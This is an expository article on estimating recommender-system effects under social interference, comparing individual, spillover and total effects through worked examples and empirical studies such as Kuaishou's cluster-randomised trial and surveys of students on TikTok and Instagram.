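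A 2022 field experiment connects shared learning to a lasting change in what people watch. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign.

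The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. When the campaign made it show them more, they watched the videos, and the recommender updated its recommendations. In the following weeks, categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos took up a larger share of the treated users' feeds. The campaign had changed only about 0.25% of the videos in those feeds each day.

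The platform trained its recommender on data from everyone, so the control users' recommendations may have moved in the same direction. Popular videos may also have gained higher scores that helped them rank in the control users' feeds. If the campaign added 10 minutes to a treated user's viewing and 2 minutes to a control user's, comparing the two would show an effect of only 8 minutes. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. They didn't measure the effect on the control users, but they give reasons to think it was limited: only 10% of users were treated, and each user's feed depends largely on their own history.

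Shared learning can't reach Ana after she closes her account, because she no longer gets recommendations. If "not served" instead means that she gets recommendations from an older algorithm on the same platform, shared learning can affect her baseline, because that algorithm still trains on Ben's clicks. If the baseline is a purely random recommender, as in Carroll and colleagues' natural preference shifts, other people's clicks don't affect which items it picks from the catalogue, but they can still affect what the catalogue contains.

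### Shared supply

Creators want an audience, and on many platforms a recommender determines how large that audience is. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that some creators believe algorithms favour provocative content and change what they make accordingly, in some cases to clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts. These posts are then available to all users, whether or not the creators are right about the algorithm.

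A recommender can also affect which creators continue. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that rewards creators with attention and earns money from advertising. Creators know their own ability, but the platform doesn't. To avoid over-rewarding them, it concentrates attention on the most able creators and the most valuable viewers. Few creators are then worth including in categories with small audiences, and a whole category may disappear from the platform. Viewers who would have enjoyed that category then can't find it, regardless of what the platform has shown them before.

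Two large field experiments support the idea that creators respond to what a recommender does. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports one that ran on a video platform for eight days in January 2021. For 10% of users, the recommender left out a random selection of highly popular creators, fewer than 0.05% of all creators on the platform. These users spent 1.34% less time watching than a control group and uploaded 2.71% more videos. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing many highly popular creators makes people think the competition is too strong for them.

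The platform could recommend the extra videos to others, including the control group. The experiment measured the number of uploads but not their effect on anyone else's viewing.

The other experiment involved 4.9 million Twitter users. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, report that it showed some users' posts more often for two weeks, which brought those users more likes, replies and retweets. On average, they responded by posting more and engaging more with other people's posts. Most users responded weakly. One additional like or reply added about 8 seconds to the average user's time on the platform over the next two weeks, but more than two minutes for the most responsive 1%. Attention may therefore most affect the people who write what everyone else reads.

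Newspapers provide evidence from beyond a platform's own users. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers between 2017 and 2024. It measured political slant by how often a headline used phrases typical of one party in Congress. The online headlines were more liberal than the print ones at most of the newspapers, but more conservative at The Wall Street Journal.

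On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. The slant of newspapers' online headlines then moved closer to that of their print versions, while the emotional tone of the online headlines stayed the same. These headlines were on the newspapers' own websites, where people without Facebook accounts also read them.

To estimate how much of the slant came from the algorithm, Shen built a model of readers, newspapers and Facebook. In the model, the algorithm roughly tripled the reward that readers' preferences alone would have given slanted content. Without this amplification, about 90% of the extra slant online would disappear. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions. The shift after July 2022 is more direct evidence, though other events that summer could have contributed to it. The comparison also misses any influence Facebook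 had on print headlines or on which stories the newspapers covered.

Some publishers may adapt to algorithm changes faster than others. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, studied another change to Facebook's algorithm, which demoted posts designed to bait people into engaging. Recently established news sites got fewer visits from Facebook relative to visits from Twitter, and some evidence suggests that the more internet-savvy sites recovered faster.

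Changes in supply affect most of the available baselines. In the X experiment, people who switched to the chronological feed still read posts by writers who may have had the algorithmic feed in mind. A random recommender has the same problem, because it draws from a catalogue that the real recommender has influenced. If techno fills a third of that catalogue because it did well in people's feeds, Carroll and colleagues' method would treat as natural any taste for techno that random slates produce.

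### Norms

People also learn what is normal from those around them, so the system can affect someone who has never used it. Suppose Ana never had an account, but most of her town did. Techno used to be an odd choice for a wedding, but through the system's influence on its users, every wedding now has some. Ana may come to expect it, or to enjoy it, without knowing where the fashion came from. For this to happen, the system has to change what its users do, and non-users have to notice and change their own views in response.

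*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025) provides experimental evidence that a system can change what its users do. A browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and the participants' own posts became less toxic. They may have picked up a different idea of how people talk online, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. Donati and Song likewise mention learning about prevailing norms as one possible reason comments changed people's attitudes.

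Neither study followed people who don't use these platforms, so the effect on non-users is plausible but much less certain than the effects of popularity counts or shared data. Ordinary experiments are also badly suited to finding it. If a new norm adds 3 points to everybody's liking for techno, it raises the treatment and control groups equally, and the difference is zero. Researchers would have to compare whole communities and wait long enough for a norm to form.

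### Which routes need a social tie

Only direct influence between friends depends on Ana knowing a particular user.

| Route | What reaches Ana | Must she know a user? | Can it reach her without an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | The music Ben plays | Yes | Yes |
| Popularity signals and comments | Download counts, charts, strangers' remarks | No | Yes, where they are public |
| Shared learning | Recommendations based on other people's clicks | No | No |
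| Shared supply | Songs and headlines written for the feed | No | Yes, if they also appear elsewhere |
| Norms | What people around her treat as ordinary | No, but she has to see how people behave | Yes |

A map of friendships is therefore not enough to find everyone a recommender affects. If researchers removed all of Ana's friends from the platform, she would still see the same charts and newspaper headlines. Routes other than friendship also make it harder to find an unaffected control group, because people who have never met may share a catalogue and a pool of training data.

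### Small trials and full deployment

Huang and colleagues concluded that there was minimal risk of interference distorting their WeChat experiment. Fewer than 10% of a participant's contacts were in the experiment. The rate at which those contacts shared articles and the rate at which participants clicked on the shared articles were also below 10%, so the product of the three is less than one in a thousand. Random assignment should also have spread any remaining influence from contacts evenly across the groups.

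The comparison is defensible because more than 90% of each participant's contacts were outside the trial and kept the ordinary version of WeChat, whichever group the participant was in. In potential-outcomes notation, a_-i was nearly the same for everyone. The experiment could therefore estimate the effect of changing one person's feed while almost everyone else's stayed the same.

Full deployment also changes a_-i. If WeChat gave everyone the new feed, the proportion of a user's contacts with that feed would rise from under 10% to 100%. Even if people shared and clicked at the same rates, the influence that passes through contacts would be more than ten times as large. Those rates might also change. One group in the experiment got a purely algorithmic feed, with no articles from friends. If everyone had that feed, nobody would see their friends' endorsements in the channel, and people might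 stop making them.

The 10% figure also counts only contacts, so it covers only the first row of the table. It doesn't measure whether the groups shared training data or whether publishers would write differently for a new feed. Publishers had little reason to adapt to a two-week trial that reached a small part of their audience.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, express the general problem as a difference between two quantities. Let ρ be the share of users who have the new version during a trial. The trial estimates

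E[Y | user has new, share ρ has new] − E[Y | user has old, share ρ has new],

but the effect of a full launch is

E[Y | everyone has new] − E[Y | everyone has old].

When ρ is small, the old version still shapes conditions for both groups in the trial. The items it made popular are still popular, most of the training data comes from it, and creators still design their work for it. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that went to users in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the algorithm had then shown the improved items more often. They don't report the size of the improvement, and a comparison made after a launch may also pick up other changes.

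Zheng and Zhao expect small trials to underestimate a new version in most cases, but trials can also overestimate one. In the Twitter experiment, boosted posts got more attention because they moved ahead of posts without a boost. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that boosting everyone's posts equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so the real effect on the selected users would disappear at full scale. With Li and colleagues' greedy algorithm, the estimate even had the wrong sign. A platform therefore can't correct its small trials by multiplying every result by the same number.

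Increasing ρ, the share of users with the new version, in stages can reveal signs of interference between users. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage in which half the users have the new version, and checking whether the estimated effect grows. Li and colleagues instead propose tracking the average outcome across all users. If it gets worse as more people receive the version that seemed better, that version is probably the wrong choice. Both checks work only if enough users have the new version, and it may be hard to guess how many are enough. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a traffic simulation in which navigation apps increased travel times and carbon emissions once the proportion of drivers using them passed a threshold. A shortcut helps when only a few drivers know about it, so a trial that stopped below the threshold would have missed the harm.

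## Which counterfactual is meant when almost everyone uses the system?

When nearly everyone Ana knows uses the recommender, "Ana without the recommender" could mean that Ana alone stops using it, or that nobody uses it. The one-user-off baseline withdraws the system from one user while everyone else keeps it. The all-off baseline withdraws it from everyone. For user i, the two baselines are

Y_i(0, all others on) and Y_i(0, all others off).

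In the table of Ana's potential outcomes, where Ben is the only other person, her two counterfactual likings for techno are 6 and 2. Her actual liking is 8.

### How the two baselines fit together

Comparing these three numbers gives three effects:

- The individual effect, Y_i(1, all others on) − Y_i(0, all others on), is what user i's own access adds when everyone else has the system.
- The spillover effect, Y_i(0, all others on) − Y_i(0, all others off), is what the system does to a person it does not serve.
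- The total effect, Y_i(1, all others on) − Y_i(0, all others off), is the difference between a world with the system and a world without it.

The total effect equals the individual effect plus the spillover effect. To prove this, subtract and add Y_i(0, all others on):

Y_i(1, on) − Y_i(0, off) = [Y_i(1, on) − Y_i(0, on)] + [Y_i(0, on) − Y_i(0, off)].

VanderWeele and colleagues likewise say that the result follows "by simple addition and subtraction". The result, which for Ana is 6 = 2 + 4, doesn't depend on who influences whom or how strongly.

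The terms direct, indirect, total and overall effect come from vaccine research. In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran considered trials that randomise twice, first picking groups and then picking people within each group. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises their definitions, the direct effect comes from changing only a person's own treatment, the indirect effect comes from changing only the treatment of others in the group, and the total effect combines the two. The overall effect compares the average outcome in a group with what it would be if nobody there got the treatment. When the system serves everyone, the overall effect is the average of the total effects.

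"Direct effect" also has a different meaning in the study of causal pathways, so *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) uses "unit-level effect" and "spillover effect" instead.

*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to split the total. If Ana's account closes before Ben's, Ana's liking for techno goes from 8 to 6 and then to 2. If Ben's closes first, it goes from 8 to 5 and then to 2. The total is 6 points either way, but Ana's own access accounts for 2 of them if Ben still has the recommender and 3 if he doesn't, because the recommender changes Ana's taste more when Ben isn't already playing techno.

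### Quitting alone and quitting together

The mental health of US teenagers has deteriorated since 2012, and some researchers blame the spread of social media. Critics reply that in many randomised trials, heavy users who quit for a few weeks felt only slightly better. Felton argues that these trials can't settle the matter, because the participants quit while their friends kept using social media, whereas the hypothesis is about the effect of mass adoption.

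Felton imagines two trials to show the difference. In the local trial, researchers pick one social media user from each school and assign them to quit or continue. In the global trial, every student in some schools quits, and nobody in the other schools is encouraged to. A student who quits alone is still affected by other students' use, like someone who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

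The formal definitions use Z_i = 1 when researchers encourage person i to quit. The local-intervention effect on person i is

Y_i(only i is encouraged to quit) − Y_i(nobody is),

and the global-intervention effect is

Y_i(everyone is encouraged to quit) − Y_i(nobody is).

Felton averages each of these over the whole population. The treatment here is quitting, so the signs are reversed. If everyone encouraged to quit does so, the local-intervention effect is minus the individual effect, and the global-intervention effect is minus the total effect.

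| Effect | Value for Ana | Hudgens and Halloran's name | In Felton's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2 | Direct effect | Local-intervention effect, −2 |
| Spillover | 4 | Indirect effect | Global minus local, −4 |
| Total | 6 | Total effect | Global-intervention effect, −6 |

In Ana's case, the one-user-off baseline lies between the actual world and the all-off baseline, but it doesn't have to. Felton describes a teenager, Alice, whose friends socialise mostly online. If Alice quits social media alone, she escapes some of its harms but sees less of her friends.

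Suppose Alice's distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 6 when everyone uses the app, 7 if only she quits and 3 if nobody uses it. The individual effect is 6 − 7 = −1, so a trial of people who quit alone would suggest that the app reduces distress. But the spillover effect is 7 − 3 = 4, which makes the total effect 3, so Alice is more distressed than she would be if nobody used the app.

A small effect of quitting alone is therefore compatible with either a large or a small total effect, and Felton doesn't endorse the claim that social media caused the decline. Determining whether the total effect is large or small takes evidence about whole groups, such as experiments that assign entire schools or villages.

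### A worked example with 1,000 users

A simple model shows how far apart the two baselines can be. Let x_i be user i's liking for techno, and suppose that

x_i = b_i + d·a_i + g·(average of x_j over the other users).

Here b_i is the part of user i's taste that comes from neither the system nor other people, and d is the immediate effect of being served. The strength of social influence is g, so user i's liking rises by g points when the average liking among the others rises by 1 point. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) studies essentially the same equation, with applications including crime and wages. In the example used here, there are 1,000 users, all served, and g = 0.8.

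First withdraw the system from everyone. By symmetry, every user's liking falls by the same amount, T. Each user loses the push d, and also loses 0.8 times the fall in everyone else's average, which is T as well. So T = d + 0.8T, which gives

T = d / (1 − 0.8) = 5d.

We can also follow the fall round by round. Everyone first loses d. Since everyone else now likes techno less, each user then loses another 0.8d, then 0.64d in response to that, and so on. These losses add up to 5d. The sum is finite only because g is below 1. If g were 1 or more, the loss in each round would be at least as large as the one before.

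Now withdraw the system from Ana only. Let u be the fall in Ana's liking and v the fall in each of the other 999 users' liking. Ana loses d plus 0.8 times the fall in the others' average:

u = d + 0.8v.

Each of the others still has the system, but responds to an average over Ana and 998 more users:

v = 0.8 (u + 998v) / 999.

Solving the two equations gives u ≈ 1.003d and v ≈ 0.004d. Ana's liking falls by 1.003d if only Ana leaves (the individual effect) and by 5d if the system shuts down for everyone (the total effect). The spillover effect is the difference, 3.997d, or about 80% of the total.

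Suppose every b_i is 0.4 and d is 1. With the system on, everyone's liking for techno is 7. If only Ana leaves, her liking falls to about 6, and if everyone leaves, everyone's falls to 2. The all-off baseline is 2 rather than 0.4 because people in this model influence each other's tastes even without a recommender.

Ana's departure also moves each of the others by 0.004d. An experiment is unlikely to detect a change that small in one person, but the changes in all 999 people add up to about 4d. The total change, including Ana's own, is thus 5d, and only about a fifth of it is in Ana.

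*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) defines an indirect effect that captures this. It is the sum of the effects of one person's treatment on everyone else, averaged over all people. In the example, it is about 4d. Averaging over pairs of people instead would give 0.004d, which would look negligible even though the indirect effect accounts for most of what the system does.

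### How sensitive the answer is to g

The value 0.8 for g is only an illustration, and the choice matters a lot. The total effect is 1.5d when g is one third, 2d when g is 0.5, and 10d when g is 0.9. With 1,000 users, the individual effect rises only from 1.003d to 1.008d as g goes from 0.8 to 0.9. An experiment that withdraws the system from isolated individuals can therefore measure d very well while providing almost no information about g.

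Glaeser and colleagues compare relationships among groups with the same relationships among individuals, and call the ratio the social multiplier. In the example it is almost 5. For membership of social groups at Dartmouth College, they estimate a multiplier of 1.4 in groups of eight students and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. In the equation above, the dormitory estimate would correspond to a g of about 0.56. For crime, they estimate 8.2 for the United States as a whole, but they don't necessarily believe social influence is that strong. People tend to live near others like themselves, which can also make group-level relationships look stronger.

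The total effect also depends on what people respond to. In the example, Ana responds to other people's tastes, which themselves depend on other people's tastes. Glaeser and colleagues also consider a version where people respond only to the forces acting on others, not to the resulting tastes. In that version the multiplier for a large group is 1 + g, so with g = 0.8 the total effect would be 1.8d instead of 5d.

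### When people move away from the crowd

Social influence can also be negative, as when some listeners lose interest in a genre once everybody likes it. Leibenstein (1950), in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers’ Demand*, included people like this in economic theory, which had usually assumed that each person's demand for a product is independent of everyone else's. A negative g can also represent competition. If x_i is the attention that creator i gets, other creators' success leaves less for creator i.

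With g = −0.5, shutting the system down for everyone first lowers each user's liking for techno by d. As techno becomes less common, it regains some of its appeal, and each user's liking recovers by 0.5d. This makes techno more common again, which lowers each user's liking by 0.25d, and so on. The total effect is

d / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67d.

The individual effect is still almost exactly d, so it overstates the total effect by about 50%. The spillover effect is about −0.33d, so the system reduces an unserved person's liking for techno.

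*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, by Heckman, Lochner and Taber, finds a much larger gap in a simulation of a $500 increase in the US college tuition subsidy. With wages held fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3%. But more graduates would compete for the same jobs, which would lower the wage advantage of a degree and make college less attractive. When the model included this effect, attendance rose by only 0.46%.

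Competition can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a new algorithm on a short-video platform looked beneficial when they compared treated and untreated creators who competed for the same viewers, but had a negative effect when they kept the two groups apart. The linear example can't produce this reversal, because d / (1 − g) has the same sign as d whenever g is below 1.

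### Which baseline suits which decision

The one-user-off baseline suits one person deciding whether to quit. Felton notes that trials of people who quit alone can inform this decision, or a parent's decision about a child.

The all-off baseline is the right one for judging a deployment, because a company deciding whether to launch a recommender, or a government deciding whether to ban it, is choosing for everyone at once. It also suits anyone asking how much of a change in people's tastes is due to the system. In the example, the individual effects add up to about 1,003d across the 1,000 users, but the system has moved them by 5,000d in total.

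The two baselines can support opposite advice without contradicting each other. While everyone else stays on the app, Alice's distress is 6 if she stays and 7 if she quits, so she does better to stay. But she would be better off if the app didn't exist. Researchers who asked her only about quitting would miss this.

A preference model trained on records from a widely used platform will tend towards the one-user-off baseline, even if its designers never chose it. This affects any penalty that compares each user with such a baseline.

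Researchers also need to define who "everyone" includes. Glaeser and colleagues advise gathering evidence at the same level as the policy. If a policy covers a whole country, a comparison between cities misses effects that spread from one city to another. Similarly, when Felton's imaginary schools give up social media, their students still read newspapers that write for social media. A substantial part of the country would have to quit to remove that influence too.

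The all-off baseline also needs a starting date. It could describe a world where the system shuts down today, or one where nobody ever launched it. Felton compares these possibilities for a 16-year-old who joined social media at 14. To find out what joining did, researchers would compare two years of use with no use. A typical trial instead takes people who have already used social media for two years and compares those who continue for another three weeks with those who stop for three weeks. If everyone stopped today, a habit such as constantly comparing oneself with others might last much longer than three weeks.

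### When only some people have the system

Few systems reach everyone, so the influence from other people usually depends on p, the share of people the system serves. In the linear example with g = 0.8, an unserved person's liking for techno is about 4dp higher than if nobody had the system. A served person's liking is d + 4dp higher, and the population average is 5dp higher.

| Share served | Unserved person | Served person | Population average |
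|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04d | 1.04d | 0.05d |
| 10% | 0.4d | 1.4d | 0.5d |
| 50% | 2d | 3d | 2.5d |
| 90% | 3.6d | 4.6d | 4.5d |
| 100% | – | 5d | 5d |

Served and unserved people differ by d in every row where both exist. A researcher who compared the two groups would get the same answer at 1% adoption as at 90%, although the average effect on the population is 90 times as large at 90%. At 90% adoption, people without an account are a poor stand-in for a world without the system, because in this example the system has already moved them by 3.6d.

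When only some people use a system, we can compare current use with no use or with wider use. For vaccines, Jia and colleagues distinguish deaths averted, which compare actual coverage with no vaccination, from deaths avertible, which compare it with higher coverage. For a recommender that serves half the population, the corresponding questions are what effect it has had so far and what would change if more people joined.

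Jia and colleagues work out the effect of a change in the share served by dividing people into three groups. Suppose the share rises from 50% to 90%. The 50% who have the system throughout and the 10% who never get it both move by 1.6d because of the newcomers. The 40% who join move by 2.6d. The average, weighted by group size, is 2d. Counting only the newcomers' own access would give 0.4d.

Vaccine researchers often do a calculation like this last one. They multiply the direct benefit of a vaccine by the number of people vaccinated, and assume that the true benefit to the population is at least as large. In simulations by Jia and colleagues, this assumption failed when the disease became more transmissible or more deadly over time. It also fails in the linear example when g is negative. If half of the 1,000 users have the system and g = −0.5, multiplying the individual effect by the number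 served gives 500d, but the true total is about 333d.

Hu and colleagues prove that if each person independently has the same probability of being served, the direct effect plus the indirect effect as they define it equals the rate at which the population's average outcome changes as that probability rises. This helps with small changes in adoption. In the example, the rate is 5d, so going from 50% to 51% adds 0.05d to the average. The result holds for any pattern of influence, but the rate may change with the probability of being served, as it does for vaccines and navigation apps. In such cases, the rate at 10% adoption may be a poor guide to what happens at 90%.

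The share is enough to determine the outcome only if it doesn't matter which users are served. Hudgens and Halloran stress that researchers often assume this because there are otherwise too many combinations of served users to estimate. The linear example satisfies the assumption, since all the other users influence Ana equally. In a real friendship network, closing Ben's account could affect Ana more than closing a hundred strangers' accounts.

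Felton suggests that if the strongest spillovers come from close friends, withdrawing the system from one small circle of friends could affect them almost as much as shutting it down for everyone. By the same reasoning, if a country allows social media only for people over 16, younger teenagers lose their accounts but can still be affected by what older people do on theirs.

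## How much larger are effects when whole groups are treated?

Researchers can estimate how much social influence adds to a system's effect by treating people together with their friends. In cluster randomisation, they divide a population into groups with many social ties within them and few between them, then randomly assign each whole group to treatment or control. Most of a person's friends then get the same assignment as that person.

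Very few studies have tested the same change on both individual users and whole groups. The most direct comparison comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of users.

### A sharing feature on Kuaishou

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou tested a package of changes meant to make people share more videos with each other, including a new video ranking and a new order for friends' icons in the sharing panel. The company ran two trials at the same time on a 2% sample of its users, with no user in both. One trial assigned users individually, and the other assigned whole clusters of users.

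To form the clusters, the engineers built a network of about 370 million monthly users. They gave each tie a weight based on the five kinds of social relationship most closely related to sharing. They then adapted a standard method, the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every user alone and repeatedly moves users into neighbouring clusters. Moving user i into cluster C improves the grouping by

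(weight of i's ties into C) − k_i K_C / 2m,

where k_i is the total weight of i's ties, K_C is the same total for all of C's members, and m is the weight of all ties in the network. The subtracted term is the weight we would expect between i and C if ties formed at random. A move therefore helps only if i has unusually strong ties to the cluster.

The ordinary Louvain algorithm tends to produce a few enormous clusters, which could unbalance a trial. The engineers added a penalty for large clusters, and removed the least connected members from any cluster that still had more than 250,000 users. This produced 73,340 clusters, which averaged 5,045 users each. The largest had 249,319.

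| Gain over the control group | Users assigned individually | Whole clusters assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Users who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Users who sent any message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

The gain in shares was about 3.4 times as large when whole clusters got the new features. Min and colleagues attribute this to people often sending a video back when they receive one. If both friends have the new features, each gives the other more to respond to.

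These figures measure behaviour, not preferences. Someone who shares more because a close friend's icon now comes first in the panel may still like the same videos.

### Why 26.6% may still be too low

Min and colleagues also checked how well the clusters separated the treatment and control groups. Of the shares that treated users sent to anyone in either group, about 50% went to other treated users under individual assignment, as we would expect by chance, and about 90% did with clusters.

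The 90% figure leaves out shares to people outside the trial, who made up most of the platform. Across all of Kuaishou, only 44.7% of shares stayed inside the sender's cluster. So a typical user in a treated cluster probably exchanged more than half of their videos with people in other clusters, most of whom had the old version.

A full launch would give the new features to those people too. Suppose the gain rises linearly with the proportion of a user's sharing partners who have the features. That proportion was close to zero in the individual trial and perhaps 45% in the cluster trial, so the gain would reach about 50% at full launch. This extrapolation is rough, and sharing could level off well before that.

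The 7.8% figure is a reasonable estimate of what the features do for one person whose friends don't have them. Min and colleagues' simulations illustrate this with networks of 10,000 people, in which treatment raised a person's own outcome by 1 and each treated friend raised it by another 0.06 on average.

| Average number of friends | True effect of treating everyone | Estimate, individual assignment | Estimate, cluster assignment |
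|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

Individual assignment estimates the effect of a person's own treatment almost exactly but misses any effect from their friends' treatment. Its estimate is the same in all three networks, although treating everyone has nearly twice the effect in the densest network as in the sparsest.

### Votes that spread through friends

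Researchers can also treat individuals and then look for changes in their friends. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a US-wide Facebook experiment on voting. Treated users saw a message that let them announce they had voted and showed how many others had done so. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends.

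The total of 340,000 is 5.7 times the direct effect. In the worked example with 1,000 users and g = 0.8, the ratio was 5. This similarity doesn't justify using 0.8 for recommenders, because voting is a public act with a strong social norm behind it. The indirect effect of 280,000 is a sum over a very large number of friendships, so a small error in the estimated effect per friend would change it a lot.

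### What students would pay for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) compared the value that US college students place on their own access to TikTok or Instagram with the value they place on the platform's existence, based on how much they said they would pay. No experiment has switched off TikTok for an entire campus.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would generate an offer, and that a student selected for the study would get it if it was higher than the lowest payment they had accepted. Asking for more than they needed couldn't raise a student's payment, but it could make them miss an offer they would have been happy with.

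The researchers then asked what that price would be if all participating students at the university were also being asked to leave. Finally, they offered a choice between keeping things as they were and deactivating every participating student's account, including the student's own. Students who chose the shutdown then had to say whether they would still choose it if keeping the platform came with, say, $60. Turning down the $60 in effect means paying $60 for the shutdown. The researchers said the other students would receive just enough money to compensate them, so that generosity wouldn't affect the choice.

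*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports these averages for four weeks:

| What the students were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own access, if others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Own access, if other students are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform on campus, according to its users | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform on campus, with non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

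The average TikTok user would want $55 to leave TikTok on their own, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus.

These values correspond to the individual and total effects. Let u(x, X) be a student's well-being, where x is 1 if the student uses the platform and 0 if not, and X is the proportion of other students who use it. For TikTok, the averages are

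- individual effect: u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55;
- total effect: u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −$24;
- spillover effect: u(0, X) − u(0, 0) = −$24 − $55 = −$79.

The average user expects that being the only one without TikTok would be $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. The spillover is larger than the individual effect and has the opposite sign, as it did for Alice, the imaginary teenager.

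The researchers asked users who wanted a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users. An agreement to quit might not last, though. Even when other students were being asked to leave, the average user still wanted $39 to give up TikTok, so many people would be tempted to go back.

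### How far to trust the dollar figures

According to the 2024 manuscript of the article, the campus shutdown would have gone ahead only if the researchers had recruited two thirds of the students at a university, which they never did. The company that supplied the participants had only about 7% of the undergraduates at these colleges on its panel. Students in the Instagram study nevertheless estimated, on average, a 45% chance of reaching two thirds, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Even if the shutdown had happened, any one student's choice would have been very unlikely to be the one that counted.

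The participants also weren't typical users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the final samples had 371 and 235 users. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who took part, so the sample probably exaggerates how many students want Instagram gone. The surveys also took place during the summer break, when students may depend more on social media to keep in touch.

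Another problem is that students could give values as low as about −$200 for the shutdown, but couldn't give a meaningful negative price for leaving alone, since anyone can leave for free. The researchers tested how much this matters by assigning −$210 to every student who needed no payment to leave. The average value of a student's own access was still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the different scales don't explain the change of sign.

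The wording of the question may matter more. Although 60% of TikTok users valued a four-week shutdown on one campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, which would be a permanent, worldwide change. It's hard to know which answer better reflects what these users want.

As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which shouldn't make non-users feel left out. People placed a positive value on map apps existing, but a lower value than on their own access. Some of the drop for social media may come from a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. But the drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps, so that dislike probably doesn't explain all of it.

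All of these numbers are predictions by students who had not experienced a campus without the platform. The students may overestimate how bad it would feel to be left out, or how pleasant it would be if everyone quit. The study also takes their preferences as given, so it can't measure how much TikTok has changed what they like.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

Whole campuses once differed in whether they had a social network. Facebook started in 2004 and reached US colleges in stages before opening to the general public in 2006, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates of its arrival with a long-running survey of college students.

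The method compares changes over time. Suppose the proportion of students with depression rises from 10% to 13% at colleges that have just got Facebook, and from 10% to 12% at colleges still waiting for it. The method would attribute one percentage point of the rise to Facebook and the other two to whatever was affecting students everywhere.

*Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports the main results as a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in generalised anxiety disorder. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause is that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

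The treatment here was Facebook's arrival on a whole campus, so the estimate combines any effect on students who never opened an account with the effect on those who did. The colleges also didn't get Facebook in random order. If depression would have risen faster at the early colleges anyway, the method would wrongly attribute part of that rise to Facebook.

The effects were small in a trial of people who quit alone. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The campus effect is larger, possibly because it includes students' effects on each other, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

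But the studies differ in too many other ways. The college study looked at a network's arrival, while the other looked at a short break from it, among different people and more than a decade later. The product had also changed. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friends, but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The college study therefore can't show what a modern recommender does to a campus. It is evidence that a social network can affect a whole group, but it doesn't measure how much larger the group effect is.

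### Why individual trials often find too little

Whether an individual trial finds too much or too little depends on what other people's treatment does. Suppose a person's own treatment changes their outcome by a, and having all of their contacts treated changes it by another s, with proportionate changes in between. Treating everyone then has an effect of a + s, but a trial estimates

a + s(α_T − α_C),

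where α_T is the average proportion of treated contacts among treated people and α_C is the same proportion among controls. Perfectly separate clusters would give α_T = 1 and α_C = 0, and the trial would find the whole effect. With individual assignment the two proportions are about equal, so the s term disappears.

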